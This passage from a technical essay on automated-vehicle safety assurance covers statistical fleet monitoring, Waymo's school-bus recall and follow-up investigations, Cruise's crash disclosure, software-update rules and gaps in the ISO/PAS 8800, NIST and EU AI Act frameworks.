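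**Independent assessment.** An independent assessor has less reason than the developer to want the safety case accepted. The Nimrod's safety case had an independent adviser, the defence company QinetiQ. Haddon-Cave found that QinetiQ had endorsed the work although its representative had not read BAE's reports. Formal independence is of little use if the assessor lacks the time or knowledge to check the case, or is unwilling to displease the client.

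The Alliance for Automotive Innovation points out that the draft GTR did not specify whether the reviewer must come from outside the company. The Alliance wants to allow internal reviewers with enough organisational separation, as ISO 26262 does. Internal reviewers know the system better and can see confidential data, but their employer benefits from the release. For a driverless vehicle, it would be sensible to use both internal and external reviewers and give the external ones access to raw results. If one entry in 100 in the company's test log were wrong, an assessor who checked 300 entries at random would have a 95% chance of finding at least one error. Checking entries takes much less work than repeating the tests, although it can't reveal tests that were never logged.

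**Quantified confidence.** Assigning a probability to each claim in a safety case can show how doubts add up. If a case needs ten sub-claims and each has a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all ten are true is about 60% if they are independent, and could be as low as 50% if they are not. A reader who sees "95%" beside every claim might easily assume the whole case is 95% certain.

The calculation is only as reliable as its inputs. The shuttle's 95% for the camera comes from counting misses, but no count can establish that the hazard list is 95% likely to be complete, so somebody has to guess that figure. Graydon and Holloway reviewed such methods in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (2017) and showed that they could produce implausible results. They also found that supporters usually offered an illustrative example instead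 of an experiment or a historical study, and concluded that the methods needed more validation before anyone used them to decide whether to release a critical system. An assessor can reasonably ask for confidence limits on measured rates, but should be suspicious of a single percentage for the whole case and ask which sub-claim its authors trust least.

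## Monitoring the fleet and controlling changes

A safety case predicts how a vehicle will behave in service, and the fleet soon produces evidence about whether that prediction was right. A developer can organise the work after release as a loop:

1. Choose indicators, each tied to a claim in the safety case.
2. Set a threshold for each indicator before the data arrives.
3. Investigate when an indicator crosses its threshold.
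4. Correct the fault, restrict where or when the vehicles drive, or withdraw them.
5. Check that the response worked, and update the safety case.

UL 4600 calls these measures safety performance indicators. Because crashes are rare, developers also count more frequent events that point to the same weakness. These indicators would suit the driverless shuttle:

| Claim in the safety case | Indicator | When to investigate |
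|---|---|---|
| The shuttle detects pedestrians in time to brake | Hard braking near pedestrians per 10,000 miles | The count is higher than chance would plausibly produce |
| The camera misses no more than one child in 1,000 | Children whom the camera missed but a slower, more accurate model finds in the recordings | The measured rate exceeds the limit |
| The shuttle avoids unlit streets in the rain | Trips that break this rule | One trip |
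| Engineers have found the important hazards | New types of pedestrian conflict per month | The number stops falling |

### When a rise exceeds chance

Suppose the shuttles brake hard near a pedestrian twice per 10,000 miles (all numbers here are invented). After an update, the fleet drives 50,000 miles in a week, so the company should expect ten events if nothing has changed. If the events are independent, the chance of seeing *k* or more is

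$$P(X\ge k)=1-\sum_{i=0}^{k-1}\frac{e^{-10}\,10^{i}}{i!}$$

| Events in the week | Events per 10,000 miles | Chance of at least this many if nothing has changed |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 2.8 | 14% |
| 16 | 3.2 | 4.9% |
| 20 | 4.0 | 0.35% |

A 40% rise, to 14 events, is weak evidence of a problem. Even a threshold of 16 events may be too low. A company that tracks 20 such indicators and investigates every result that would occur by chance less than 5% of the time will have about one false alarm a week. Raising the threshold to 20 events would reduce that to fewer than four a year.

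With the stricter threshold, the company takes longer to detect a real problem. If the update has doubled the rate of hard braking, the company has only a 53% chance of counting at least 20 events in the first week. If it counts over two weeks and sets the threshold at 34, it has an 85% chance of detecting the increase, with about the same rate of false alarms.

The old rate is also uncertain because it is an estimate. If it comes from 100 events in 500,000 miles, allowing for that uncertainty raises the last figure in the table from 0.35% to about 0.6%. Events can also cluster, so ten hard stops at one street festival are closer to one piece of evidence than to ten.

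Hard braking can cross the threshold even if the update did not make the shuttle less safe. The shuttle may be detecting people later, but there may also be more people on the streets, or the new software may be braking for people whom the old software drove past. A fall in hard braking can also be a bad sign, because a vehicle does not brake for a pedestrian it fails to detect. Counting hard-braking events per encounter with a pedestrian removes the effect of busier streets, and reviewing the recordings can separate the other explanations.

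### Waymo and the stopped school buses

US drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that is loading or unloading children with its red lights flashing. During the 2025–26 school year, Waymo's robotaxis repeatedly passed such buses. An indicator based on hard braking would miss this failure.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| August 20, 2025 | Waymo begins releasing software that predicts other road users' intentions in a new way; most of the fleet has it by mid-September |
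| September 22 | First event that Waymo later links to the change |
| October 17 | NHTSA opens an investigation |
| November 5–17 | Waymo installs a fix in stages |
| December 10 | Waymo files a recall covering 3,067 vehicles |
| January 12, 2026 | A robotaxi passes a bus in Austin after a remote worker gives it a wrong answer |
| January 23 | The NTSB opens an investigation |
| March 25 | A robotaxi passes another bus in Austin |
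| November 6 | NHTSA begins to examine whether the fix was adequate |

According to Waymo's filing, published as NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), its software already had a feature for getting out of the way of priority vehicles, including school buses. After the August release changed the predictions, the software classified some robotaxis that were stopping or had stopped for a bus as blocking it, and they drove on. The fix prevents the software from prioritizing getting out of the way over staying still for a bus with flashing lights or an extended stop arm.

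Waymo's monitoring caught the problem. It flagged the September 22 event, which had not led to a citation, and in October engineers looked into a rise in the number of buses passed. But Waymo took 38 days from that first event to decide on a fix and another 18 to finish installing it. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) gave the fleet's mileage as about two million miles a week, so the robotaxis drove roughly 16 million miles in those 56 days.

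NHTSA opened its investigation because of a media report about a different kind of encounter. In Atlanta, also on September 22, a robotaxi came out of a side street beside a stopped bus, paused, and drove around the front of the bus, close to children who were getting off. The agency thought similar incidents had very likely happened before.

### What happened after the fix

Austin's school district told Waymo in November that cameras on its school buses had recorded 19 violations by Waymo vehicles since the start of the school year, about 1.5 a week. In one, a student was still in the road. According to the district's letter, which NHTSA (2025) published, five of the violations came after Waymo gave an assurance on November 5 that software updates were in place. Waymo began installing the updates that day and did not reach every vehicle until November 17, so those five violations do not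 prove that the fix failed. To judge a fix, investigators need to know which software each vehicle was running when the violation occurred.

The violations continued after the fix. The district had counted 24 by mid-January, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses*. That is five more in about eight weeks, of which roughly five were school weeks. At the earlier rate, the district should have seen seven or eight, but chance would produce five or fewer about a quarter of the time. Austin's numbers therefore can't show that the fix reduced the rate.

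Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA has now opened a recall query, a review of whether a recall solved the problem, covering 2,895 vehicles. The agency said that most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo reported the fix complete. The total number of incidents is confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), a blog post that draws on the agency's notice. But if the total includes the 14 violations that Austin recorded before Waymo's assurance, at least 15 must have happened after the fix.

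The rate of incidents can fall after a fix even if most of the incidents happen after it. Suppose a fleet passes 20 stopped school buses in the nine weeks before a fix and 30 in the 30 school weeks after it (invented numbers). Most of the incidents happen after the fix, but the weekly rate has fallen by more than half. The most useful figure would be the share of stopped buses that the robotaxis pass. In its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asked how many stopped school buses each vehicle had encountered, which is the number needed to calculate that share.

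St-Pierre (2026) reports in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* that Waymo says it has received no school-bus citations since March. That is encouraging, but the period includes a summer holiday, and not every violation leads to a citation. NHTSA has not concluded that the fix was inadequate. The NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause, and the safety researcher Koopman expected its final report to take 12 to 24 months (*NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*).

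### Did perception or decision-making fail?

The recalled defect was a failure of decision-making. According to Waymo, the robotaxis had already begun to yield to the bus, so they had detected it. The company says they then wrongly predicted the bus's next move and gave priority to the wrong rule. The fix Waymo describes is consistent with this explanation.

Waymo explained the Atlanta incident differently, saying that the bus was blocking a driveway its vehicle was leaving and that the lights and stop sign were not visible (NewsNation, *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show*). That would have limited what the vehicle could perceive. But a vehicle that recognises a school bus and can't see its signals can wait, so the decision to go was also at fault.

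Human error also contributed to the January 12 incident. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes an empty robotaxi that stopped for a bus in Austin and sent a remote assistance worker in Michigan a query about whether it was a school bus with active signals. The worker wrongly answered "No", and the robotaxi drove past the extended stop arms. Its software had been uncertain and had safely kept the robotaxi stopped until it received that answer. Fixing the rule about blocking buses would not have prevented this incident.

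Five human drivers passed the same bus. Waymo considered how often people do this before it decided on the recall. *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (Axios, 2025) reports that the company believed its update had made the robotaxis better than human drivers in this situation. That may be true, but a careful driver stops for the bus, and a software fault, unlike a bad driver's habits, can spread to 3,000 other cars in a release.

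### Why listing the risk did not prevent it

Two years before the recall, Carlton and Eshete gave a high score in their traffic sign register to the risk that a vehicle passes a school bus because it does not recognise the stop sign. No public evidence shows that Waymo used the register, so the case does not test whether following it would have worked. The case does show what a developer could miss by relying on such an entry.

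The entry described the right outcome but only one of its causes. A team that owned the sign recogniser could have tested it on thousands of extended stop arms, met every target and marked the risk as under control. The robotaxis would still have driven on, because the fault was in prediction and planning. An entry for "the vehicle passes a stopped school bus", whatever the cause, would have needed an owner with authority over the whole vehicle, who could have asked for tests of how long it stays stopped.

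The August release might not have prompted anyone to reopen the entry either. Carlton and Eshete want the register kept up to date throughout the product's life, but a change to prediction software does not obviously affect an entry about sign recognition. Tying each risk to an indicator, such as the number of buses passed, helps because the number goes up whichever component is responsible.

The register also recommends giving the public a way to report incidents immediately, and warning the public about serious risks until the company has fixed them. The cameras on Austin's buses served much the same purpose as a reporting channel, because they gave the district evidence that did not depend on Waymo's own monitoring.

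### Restricting service while engineers look for the cause

A company can keep its vehicles away from situations where they fail, even before it understands why they fail. Austin's school district asked Waymo to stop driving during school pick-up and drop-off times, and on November 24, 2025, Topka asked on NHTSA's behalf whether the company had done so (*School Bus Follow Up Austin*, 2025). School Bus Fleet reported that Waymo had not paused its service, and the district was still asking it to in January.

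Waymo acted differently in two other cases. When its vehicles drove into freeway construction zones in 2026, it restricted freeway driving until it could find the causes. It began installing new software on June 16 and returning to freeways on June 25, according to its recall report (NHTSA, 2026). It also tightened its weather limits while it worked on a permanent remedy for a fault that could lead a vehicle to drive into floodwater, according to a letter from NHTSA (2026).

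Once violations continued after the fix, Waymo should have tried pausing service in Austin for a few hours on school days or avoiding routes with scheduled bus stops. Either would have disrupted service much less than leaving the freeways. The main argument against a pause is that some passengers would have travelled with human drivers, who also pass school buses. Waymo also pointed to its low rate of crashes that injure pedestrians, in a statement quoted in FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*, but that rate covers all streets and does not measure how often its robotaxis pass a stopped bus.

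### The Cruise collision

In October 2023, a robotaxi belonging to Cruise, then a subsidiary of General Motors, dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco while pulling over. A human driver had caused the first impact, so an indicator that recorded only who caused each crash would have missed the robotaxi's failure. Companies therefore also need to review what their vehicles do after an impact.

Cruise then failed to give regulators a full account of the crash. Its first reports to NHTSA left out the dragging. Staff played video of the crash in meetings with officials but did not point out the dragging, and poor internet connections interrupted some of the playback. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits that month. In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty, and it paid a $500,000 criminal fine after admitting it had submitted a false report.

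The incomplete disclosure also affected safety, because an authority that believes a vehicle stopped after the impact has no reason to ask whether the rest of the fleet would pull over in the same way.

### What companies have to report

NHTSA's standing order gives companies five days to report the more serious crashes, such as those that kill someone or injure a pedestrian, and lets them report many minor ones monthly. In January 2026, for example, a Waymo vehicle struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. The company told NHTSA the same day and filed the required report five days later, according to NHTSA (2026).

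The order does not require a report when a robotaxi passes a school bus without hitting anything, which helps explain why NHTSA heard about the Atlanta incident from the media. The agency can demand information once it opens an investigation, as it did with Waymo, but it first has to learn of a possible problem. Its planned performance standard for automated driving would address behaviour before a crash, but that standard is still years away.

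UN Regulation No. 185 would be broader if it takes effect. According to UN News, manufacturers would have to monitor and report how their vehicles perform in service, and each vehicle would have to record safety-relevant data. The reports could cover events such as a vehicle passing a stopped school bus, as well as crashes. How much authorities learn will depend on which events manufacturers have to report and how quickly. UNECE's draft guidance also includes monitoring after deployment.

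Both sets of rules rely on the company to find and describe its own failures. The Cruise case shows why an authority needs access to the original recordings, and the Austin case shows why a source the company does not control is useful.

Neither covers factory robots. In the United States, employers have to report deaths and serious injuries at work, but the company that made the robot does not. A robot maker that wants to count near misses usually has to arrange for its customers to share the data.

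### Retraining and remote updates

An update can invalidate evidence for parts of the system that nobody changed. Suppose the shuttle's developer retrains the camera detector and measures its miss rates again. The lidar is the same, but the evidence for it is no longer valid, because the 600 staged encounters tested the lidar on people the old camera model missed, and the new model may miss different people.

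A developer therefore needs to record which software version each piece of evidence came from and which claims depend on it. In Waymo's August release, for example, an existing feature for getting out of the way became dangerous only when a different part of the software began to supply it with different predictions.

#### Regression tests

In regression testing, engineers run a new version on situations that the old version handled correctly and on past failures that they have fixed. They need to compare individual cases as well as totals, because a new version can fail less often overall but still fail in cases that the old one handled. For example, an old detector might miss ten of 10,000 people and a new one eight. If the two detectors have only two misses in common, the new one misses six people whom the old one found.

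The tests must also include enough examples of each important situation. Suppose a vehicle running a new release wrongly drives past 2% of stopped school buses. The chance that 20 bus scenarios would reveal no failure is about 67%. With 150 varied scenarios, it falls to about 5%. Each scenario also has to last long enough, because a vehicle that stops correctly but drives off too soon, eight seconds later, will pass a five-second test.

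Developers can also run new software on vehicles in service without giving it control, and compare its choices with those of the software that is driving. This could reveal that a new version would pull away from a stopped bus too early. The method is less useful for showing what would happen next, because the vehicle never carries out the new version's choices.

#### Rules for updates

UN Regulation No. 156 covers software updates for road vehicles. A manufacturer needs a certified management system for updates and must track which software its vehicles run. Before it sends an update, it must check whether the change affects anything an authority approved and, if necessary, get further approval. Remote updates need protection against tampering. If an installation fails, the vehicle must return to the earlier version or go into a safe state.

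These rules make it harder for an unauthorised or undocumented update to reach a car, but a correctly signed and recorded update can still contain a worse detector. The United States does not apply the regulation, so Waymo could install its school-bus fix without federal approval and file the recall afterwards. This allowed it to act quickly, but no authority reviewed the August release or the fix before the robotaxis used them.

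#### Staged release

A developer can limit the harm from a bad update by installing it on a few vehicles first, then on more if the indicators stay within their thresholds. While both versions are in service, the developer can compare them in the same city during the same week, so that weather and school holidays affect both. The developer also needs a way to restore the old version quickly.

When an update is itself a safety fix, staging it leaves the remaining vehicles with the known defect for longer. Waymo took 12 days to install its fix, and one of the citations it linked to the defect came during that period, on November 14. Restricting the vehicles still waiting for the update would avoid this problem.

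The first vehicles to receive a release also need to encounter enough safety-critical situations to reveal errors. If a release wrongly passes 1% of stopped school buses and the first group encounters 500 of them, it will pass about five, and the chance that it passes none is below 1%. Distance driven doesn't guarantee this exposure, because in July, when many schools are closed, the same vehicles could drive just as far without encountering a school bus.

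## What the frameworks leave uncovered

A company may build its trained models under several frameworks at once, each with its own terms and its own standard for sufficient evidence. The authority that approves a vehicle or an update then has to judge the result. The UN's vehicle forum has been comparing the frameworks since 2025, which makes the gaps easier to find.

### The UN working group on AI

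UNECE's *AI* (2025) explains that Britain and Germany proposed the group because carmakers were presenting vehicles in which AI performed safety-critical functions, and approval authorities had no frame of reference for auditing how the companies had developed the AI. Several UN regulations, including the one on emergency braking in cars, already required a functional safety assessment. But according to UNECE, no UN framework covered the assessment of AI inside such a system. An authority could check the braking electronics against established practice but had no comparable basis for checking the pedestrian detector.

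The April 2026 version of the group's catalogue, which GlobalAutoRegs (2026) summarises, lists 23 risks across five stages of a model's life: specification, model design and training, data, verification and validation, and use on the road. For each risk, it refers to relevant material in ISO/PAS 8800, the NIST AI framework, the EU AI Act and other standards. The entries include data poisoning, in which someone corrupts the training data, and concept drift, in which the right answer changes although the input looks the same. For example, if a city starts letting cyclists ride through red lights, a model trained before the change will still predict that they stop.

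A shorter list, from carmakers and suppliers, had 14 risks, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Britain proposed adding six that come from the organisation, such as unclear responsibilities, testers who are not independent of the developers, and safety processes that decay. Uber's self-driving division had some of these problems in 2018. UNECE's *Draft Reference Document for the use of Artificial Intelligence*, which went to the forum in June 2026, includes seven risks that span a system's whole life, one of which is weak governance.

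Members disagree about what the document is for. Germany and Japan want it to recommend requirements on datasets, test criteria, thresholds and checks throughout the vehicle's life, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026). The American Automotive Policy Council, which represents US carmakers, wants neutral statements of fact that do not pre-empt regulation. The United States put brackets around whole sections while it consulted at home. Since 2025, the EU has wanted to keep the option of binding rules open.

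The newest draft, dated August 28, 2026, follows a plan, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), to move the table of risks and practices to an annex and organise the main text by theme. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the group advised its drafters in October to keep the language conceptual and avoid prescriptive instructions. Conceptual language suits a text that has to work under both type approval and self-certification, but it does little for the auditor whose problem led to the group's creation and who still needs to know whether 10,000 test images are enough. Sweden's representative said in March 2026 that the forum would eventually have to clarify how authorities should assess AI.

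The group originally had until June 2026 to deliver its first results but now has another year. It plans to submit a formal document to the forum's June 2027 session (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). Working documents are due 12 weeks ahead, so the group needs to settle the main disputes by about the end of March 2027. The result will be a reference document, which creates no duties for manufacturers.

### Three risks under three frameworks

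The table shows how three of the frameworks in the catalogue deal with distribution shift, poor test coverage and weak governance. The evidence column gives examples of what a developer could show an assessor. The AI Act's duties can apply to road vehicles only through future vehicle rules, but they are a useful comparison.

| Risk and framework | What the framework demands | Evidence that could satisfy it | Number it sets |
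|---|---|---|---|
| **Distribution shift** | | | |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Data that is recent and matches what the vehicle will meet; measures during operation | Street counts compared with the dataset; checks on fleet data | None |
| NIST AI framework | A record of how far results generalise; monitoring in use | Results by condition; a monitoring plan | None |
| EU AI Act | Data suited to the place of use; consistent performance throughout the system's life | Records of where the data came from; monitoring after sale | None |
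| **Poor test coverage** | | | |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Pass/fail criteria for every test of an AI component | Results on independent data from across the ODD | None; the developer sets the pass marks |
| NIST AI framework | Tests in conditions like those of use | Documented metrics and test sets | None |
| EU AI Act | Tests against metrics and thresholds fixed in advance | A dated test plan and signed reports | None; the provider sets the thresholds |
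| **Weak governance** | | | |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Safety management for the AI work | A safety plan, named roles and independent reviews | None |
| NIST AI framework | Clear roles, and leaders who answer for decisions about risk | A risk register and minutes of decisions | None |
| EU AI Act | A quality management system with assigned responsibilities | Written procedures and audit records | Only for records, such as six months for logs |

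A developer could meet every requirement in the table with a detector that misses one child in 50, as long as it had set the limit at one in 40 and documented everything. The AI Act's rule that developers set thresholds before testing is still valuable. It would have caught the mistake in SMIRK, the simulated braking system, whose developers declared success against a looser limit than the one they had written down.

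Monitoring for distribution shift has the same weakness. One change request to the UN draft, as summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, would have companies check periodically for drift between data and model and re-evaluate the safety argument when they find it. In a hypothetical case, a detector misses 2% of scooter riders and 0.1% of everyone else, and scooter riders rise from 1% to 3% of the people the vehicle encounters. The overall miss rate then rises by about a third, from 0.119% to 0.157%. The company could call that drift and reopen its safety case or dismiss it as noise, and an assessor could not object by pointing to a threshold, because the request as summarised contains none.

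UNECE's *Considerations on Artificial Intelligence in the context of road vehicles* (2024) recommends that AI software updates not "significantly modify" certified functions without further certification. If a retrained detector misses fewer people overall but misses some the old version detected, it is hard to say whether the change is significant.

### Why hardware targets don't cover learned errors

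The target failure rates in ISO 26262 apply only to random hardware faults, such as a failed memory cell. For ASIL D, the target is fewer than one dangerous failure per 100 million hours (10⁻⁸ per hour).

The detector described earlier, whose misses sometimes persist through all five camera frames, misses a pedestrian in about one of every 2,000 conflicts. With one conflict every 50 miles and an average speed of 25 mph, the vehicle has a conflict every two hours and misses a pedestrian about every 4,000 hours. That is 25,000 times the failure rate that ASIL D allows for hardware, and it could happen even while the computer meets that hardware limit.

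ISO/PAS 8800 (*Road vehicles*, 2024) covers more kinds of error, listing "output insufficiencies, systematic errors and random hardware errors" within its scope. A missed pedestrian is normally an output insufficiency, but the document leaves each project to set the acceptable rate of such errors.

The hardware target would not work well for learned errors, because the two kinds of error arise differently. A memory cell fails after some number of hours wherever the vehicle is, whereas a detector fails when someone it can't recognise appears. If the same vehicle moves to a city where such people are ten times as common, its misses rise tenfold while its hardware failure rate stays about the same. A limit on learned errors therefore has to be set per encounter and for stated conditions.

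### When there is no component to test

Engineers may be unable to apply even a good limit to an end-to-end model. Under ISO/PAS 8800, a limit applies to a component with its own requirement, such as "detect a stop sign in 95% of frames". An end-to-end model may have no output that means "stop sign", so engineers can't measure how often it detects one.

The driverless shuttle's developer could split the main claim between the camera and the lidar, so 20,000 people and 600 staged camera failures were enough to test it. If one network combined both sensors and chose the path, the developer could not split the claim and would need 600,000 conflicts without a miss, about 29 times as many encounters.

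ISO 26262 lets engineers divide a demanding safety requirement between two sufficiently independent parts, each of which can then meet a lower Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL). A single trained network has no independent parts, so the whole network must meet the highest ASIL that any of its functions needs.

Developers can partly restore the boundary by training the network to produce a list of objects along with its path, but the path may not depend on the list. As a hypothetical example, suppose that in 1,000 staged encounters the list includes the pedestrian 999 times, but the vehicle fails to brake five times. In at least four of those failures, the list included the pedestrian and the vehicle still did not brake. A test of the list would show a miss rate of 0.1%, although the vehicle's failure rate is 0.5%.

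A better remedy is to put a safety check outside the network. If the shuttle keeps its lidar channel as a separate way to trigger the brakes, the end-to-end model has to handle only 999 people in 1,000, and the developer can again test the two parts one at a time. The lidar channel must still work in the cases where the model fails, and it can't correct errors unrelated to solid objects in the path, such as driving away from a stopped school bus too early.

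Defenders of end-to-end models can fairly reply that boundaries between components cause accidents too. In the Tempe crash, Uber's software discarded the pedestrian's earlier positions whenever her label changed, a fault in how the components shared information. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* warns that components that each pass verification can still fail when combined, because their assumptions conflict. For example, engineers may verify that a detector finds people within 80 m, while the planner relies on detecting them at 120 m. Component tests therefore cannot replace tests of the whole vehicle, but they make strong claims practical to test and help investigators find causes. An end-to-end design gives up much of both advantages.

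Regulators know about the problem but have not solved it. UNECE's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a UN draft from May 2026 that lists end-to-end systems as a driving function, alongside perception and planning. This listing does not specify what an assessor should accept in place of a component test. Robots that run on a single learned policy pose the same problem, and ISO/PAS 8800 does not apply to them.

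### Fairness and privacy

Safety standards deal with unequal performance only if somebody treats it as a hazard. An overall miss rate can hide a much higher rate for children, even if the test data has all nine of the properties in ISO/PAS 8800. Children make up a small share of representative data because they make up a small share of people on the street, and none of the nine properties requires a developer to compare results for children and adults. One of the change requests would use the nine properties to check data throughout the UN document, which would help with leaks and bad labels but would not reveal the higher miss rate for children.

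The UN group has argued about how to address bias. Canada proposed describing it as "systematic performance disparities", which engineers can test for. OICA and CLEPA, the international associations of carmakers and suppliers, asked the group to delete the paragraph on these disparities and keep the one before it. They may have thought the two overlapped, since a group of people that the detector often misses is arguably just poorly covered by the data. But the separate paragraph is worth keeping, because children are smaller and can be harder to detect even when data is plentiful.

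General AI frameworks address bias more explicitly. NIST lists fairness among its characteristics of trustworthy AI, and the AI Act requires providers to examine their data for biases that could affect health, safety or fundamental rights. But NIST's framework is voluntary, and the Act's requirement does not directly bind makers of road vehicles, even though a vehicle with biased detection could run over the people it misses.

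The absence of privacy from safety standards is easier to justify, because data protection law already covers it in many countries and safety engineers are not the right people to enforce it. But companies still face a conflict between keeping video as safety evidence and deleting it to protect bystanders. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation allows a company to keep personal data only as long as the purpose requires, but does not set a number of days. Neither safety assessors nor privacy regulators have a rule for weighing the other's concern, so the company should write down the reason for its retention period and show the same document to both.

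### Merging three frameworks into one

A developer who follows several frameworks may write the same risk assessment three times. Butt, Iqbal and Iqbal (2026), in *UGAF-ITS*, tried to remove the duplication for intelligent transport systems, in which vehicles, roadside equipment and cloud software work together. They combined ISO/IEC 42001, the AI Act and the NIST framework in five phases:

1. They broke the texts into 154 separate obligations: 55 from ISO/IEC 42001, 37 from the AI Act and 62 from NIST.
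2. They labelled each obligation by subject, type, required evidence and the part of the system it concerns.
3. They compared pairs of obligations. Two could merge if they required the same action on the same thing, such as a risk register.
4. They wrote one control, meaning a practice that the organisation keeps in place, for each merged group. If one obligation was stricter, the control adopted it. If neither was, the control kept both.
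5. They listed the documents that would prove each control and assigned them to the vehicle, the roadside or the cloud.

Merging the frameworks produced 12 controls and 20 documents. Butt and colleagues estimate that a company working through the frameworks separately would need 37 documents, so the merged version requires 45.9% fewer. Risk management was the easiest area to merge, with 53 obligations reduced to two controls. Human oversight was harder because the AI Act describes in much more detail than the other two frameworks how people must be able to intervene.

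They then applied the scheme to four invented deployments, from a city junction with 12 AI components and three owners to a rural junction with two components and one owner. In the two deployments that had all three tiers, the controls covered an average of 91.7% of the obligations. The scheme reduced the number of documents by between 25%, at the rural junction, and 50%, on a bus corridor.

The coverage figure looks better than it should because Butt and colleagues excluded about eight of the AI Act's obligations and ten of NIST's as unsuitable for technical controls. Coverage falls to about 76% for each of those two frameworks when all their obligations are counted. The document saving also depends on the authors' own estimate of how many documents the separate paperwork would require. The saving drops to 39.4% if that number is 33 and rises to 51.2% if it is 41.

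Other limits are more serious for anyone who wants to use the scheme as evidence. No outside expert has checked the merging, and the team has not yet measured whether two people following its rules would merge the same obligations. Reducing the 12 controls to eight would leave most of the structural measures unchanged, so those measures can't show that 12 is the right number. The paper also treats vehicle safety components as directly subject to the AI Act's high-risk duties from August 2026. The EU has since postponed those duties, and they would not have applied directly to road vehicles anyway.

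The scheme also leaves out ISO 26262 and ISO 21448, and its software collects only each component's name, location, risk level and owner. A pedestrian detector that misses one person in ten gets the same coverage score as one that misses one in a million. Butt and colleagues say that coverage does not establish compliance, and it is even weaker evidence of safety.

The scheme's most useful contribution is to trace who holds the evidence. In one example, a smart junction fails to detect a pedestrian. The carmaker blames the roadside data, the roadside supplier blames an update from the cloud, and the cloud operator blames the roadside unit's configuration. Each can show that it followed a framework, but none has the complete record. The scheme requires every owner to keep version numbers and incident summaries that the others can match. It can also flag a supplier that ships a trained model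 but operates nothing, though only a contract can make that supplier hand over its test results.

ISO has its own plan for connecting the frameworks. In June 2026 it began a technical report on applying ISO/PAS 8800 to automotive uses, according to DIN's *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases* (2026). ISO and the British standards body BSI have also told the UN group that a full ISO 8800, planned for 2029, could link general AI standards with the needs of the car industry. Building on ISO/PAS 8800 seems more promising for pedestrian safety than merging management frameworks, because it is the document that deals with how models fail.

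### Would fixed thresholds be premature?

Many framework developers would not consider the missing numbers a defect, and they intended the overlap. ISO/PAS 8800 builds on the older safety standards, and NIST tells users to adopt their own sector's risk criteria where they exist. Three requirements to monitor a system after release may create extra paperwork, but they do not make the system less safe, and one team may notice what another overlooked.

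There is also a strong case against a universal threshold. In the earlier miss budgets, a car could miss one pedestrian in two million conflicts and the slow shuttle one in 200,000, because a collision with the shuttle is less likely to kill. Applying the car's limit to both would keep acceptable shuttles off the road, while applying the shuttle's limit would let cars cause ten times the intended number of deaths. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* likewise assumes no common level of acceptable risk across different kinds of robot. It proposes grading the strength of a safety claim from T0 to T5 for a particular machine, task and setting.

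A regulator could also set a target that nobody can verify. If it applied the ASIL D hardware target to missed pedestrians, the car with one conflict every two hours would be allowed to miss one person in 50 million conflicts. To show that by driving alone, the developer would need 150 million conflicts without a miss, or about 7.5 billion miles, and would have to start again after a major retraining.

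These are good reasons for the UN not to set one miss rate for every vehicle, but much weaker reasons for letting a manufacturer avoid setting its own. An authority could require each manufacturer to state how many pedestrians its system may miss per conflict, show the calculation linking this limit to the acceptable number of deaths, and report the upper confidence limit on the miss rate separately for adults and children. For an end-to-end model, the limit would apply to failures to brake. A shuttle and a car would then have different limits, and an assessor could check both.

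The proposal from Germany and Japan, with its test criteria and thresholds, leaves room for such a rule. Another change request would scale the depth of the work to the risk, using ASIL ratings and the analysis under ISO 21448, so a model that predicts when a window will fog up would need much less evidence than one that detects pedestrians. Written limits would also let regulators compare, after a few years, what manufacturers promised with what their fleets did, and so judge much better whether a common threshold makes sense.
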